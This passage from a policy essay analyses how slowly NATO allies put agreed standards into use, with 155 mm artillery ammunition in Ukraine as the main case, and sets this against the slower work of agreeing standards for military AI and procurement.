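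There is a good argument for letting staff use a system before writing standards for training or data formats, because those standards improve with experience. The argument is weaker for accountability, because if a commander acts on a target that Maven has wrongly identified, it will be too late to decide who should have checked it.

### Shells that share a standard

The war in Ukraine has been a hard test of how well ratified standards for artillery ammunition work in practice. Western armies have used 155 mm shells for decades, and NATO has standards for them. From 2022 Ukraine received many kinds of howitzer and shells from many countries, and its gunners could not assume that every shell would work equally well in every gun.

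Two shells of the same diameter can differ in weight, shape, fuse and propellant. The gun's computer needs data for each combination to aim accurately, and the gun's manufacturer may not have tested whether an unfamiliar propellant is safe in the barrel. Gunners then have to sort the shells, find the right firing data or leave some of the ammunition unused.

In October 2023 Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, said that 14 countries reserved the right to deviate from the 155 mm ammunition standard, and criticised protectionism in the industry. NATO's rules allow such reservations. A government may have good reasons for one, such as large stocks of older shells, but each reservation makes it less likely that any two allies can share ammunition.

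When only some allies use a standard, it loses more of its value than the share of users suggests. In the earlier example of a standard for testing drone software, 18 of the 32 allies ratified, but only 12 gave a date for putting it into use. Thirty-two allies form 496 pairs, and 12 allies form 66. So 38% of the allies would be using the method, but only 13% of the possible pairs could rely on each other's results. If only the nine allies without reservations had fully comparable results, the figure would be 7%.

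NATO's defence ministers launched an initiative in October 2024 to improve standardization, including how well allies implement agreed standards. There seem to be no public figures on what it has changed, or on how many allies fully apply any particular STANAG. NATO's database records the date by which each ally intends to implement a standard, but this doesn't prove that units have the equipment.

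Ammunition is probably too pessimistic a guide to how quickly allies would adopt AI standards. Armies keep shells and guns for decades, so a new standard spreads only as they replace old stock. If an army replaced a tenth of its radios each year, the average radio would stay in use for about five years after the allies agreed on a new standard, however quickly they had reached agreement. Software can change overnight, and an ally could start using a common AI test in its next contract. It would mainly need trained testers and some test images.

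### Agreement or procurement

For standards that already exist, national adoption is probably slower than reaching agreement was. Evidence for this includes the 155 mm case, the allies' late payments to DIANA, the obsolete requirements that Palestini described and the lack of orders from a new catalogue. Allowing NATO to outvote an objector would not solve any of these problems, because the governments concerned had already agreed.

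With AI, by contrast, the slower step so far is agreeing a standard, or drafting it beforehand. NATO has no public certification standard for governments to apply, and Maven shows that a buyer can be ready before the rule-makers are. Agreeing a standard and using it also overlap, because governments that try to harmonise their requirements before buying together are negotiating a kind of standard as part of the procurement.

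NATO could settle much of this by publishing the dates when each standard was drafted and promulgated, and when each ally's first unit could use it. If agreement took 24 months and the typical ally needed another 40 to put the standard into use, halving the time to agree would shorten the total by 12 months out of 64, or 19%. If the typical ally needed only six months, the same change would shorten the total by 40%, and critics of consensus would be right to focus on the time it takes to agree.

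The same method would work for the Rapid Adoption Action Plan. Each ally could report when it identified a need, finished its market research, completed testing, signed a contract and put the product into service. NATO could then publish the median time for each stage and the share of projects that met the 24-month aim. It should count abandoned projects too. The first projects begun under the plan reach 24 months in June 2027, so NATO could publish its first figures that summer.
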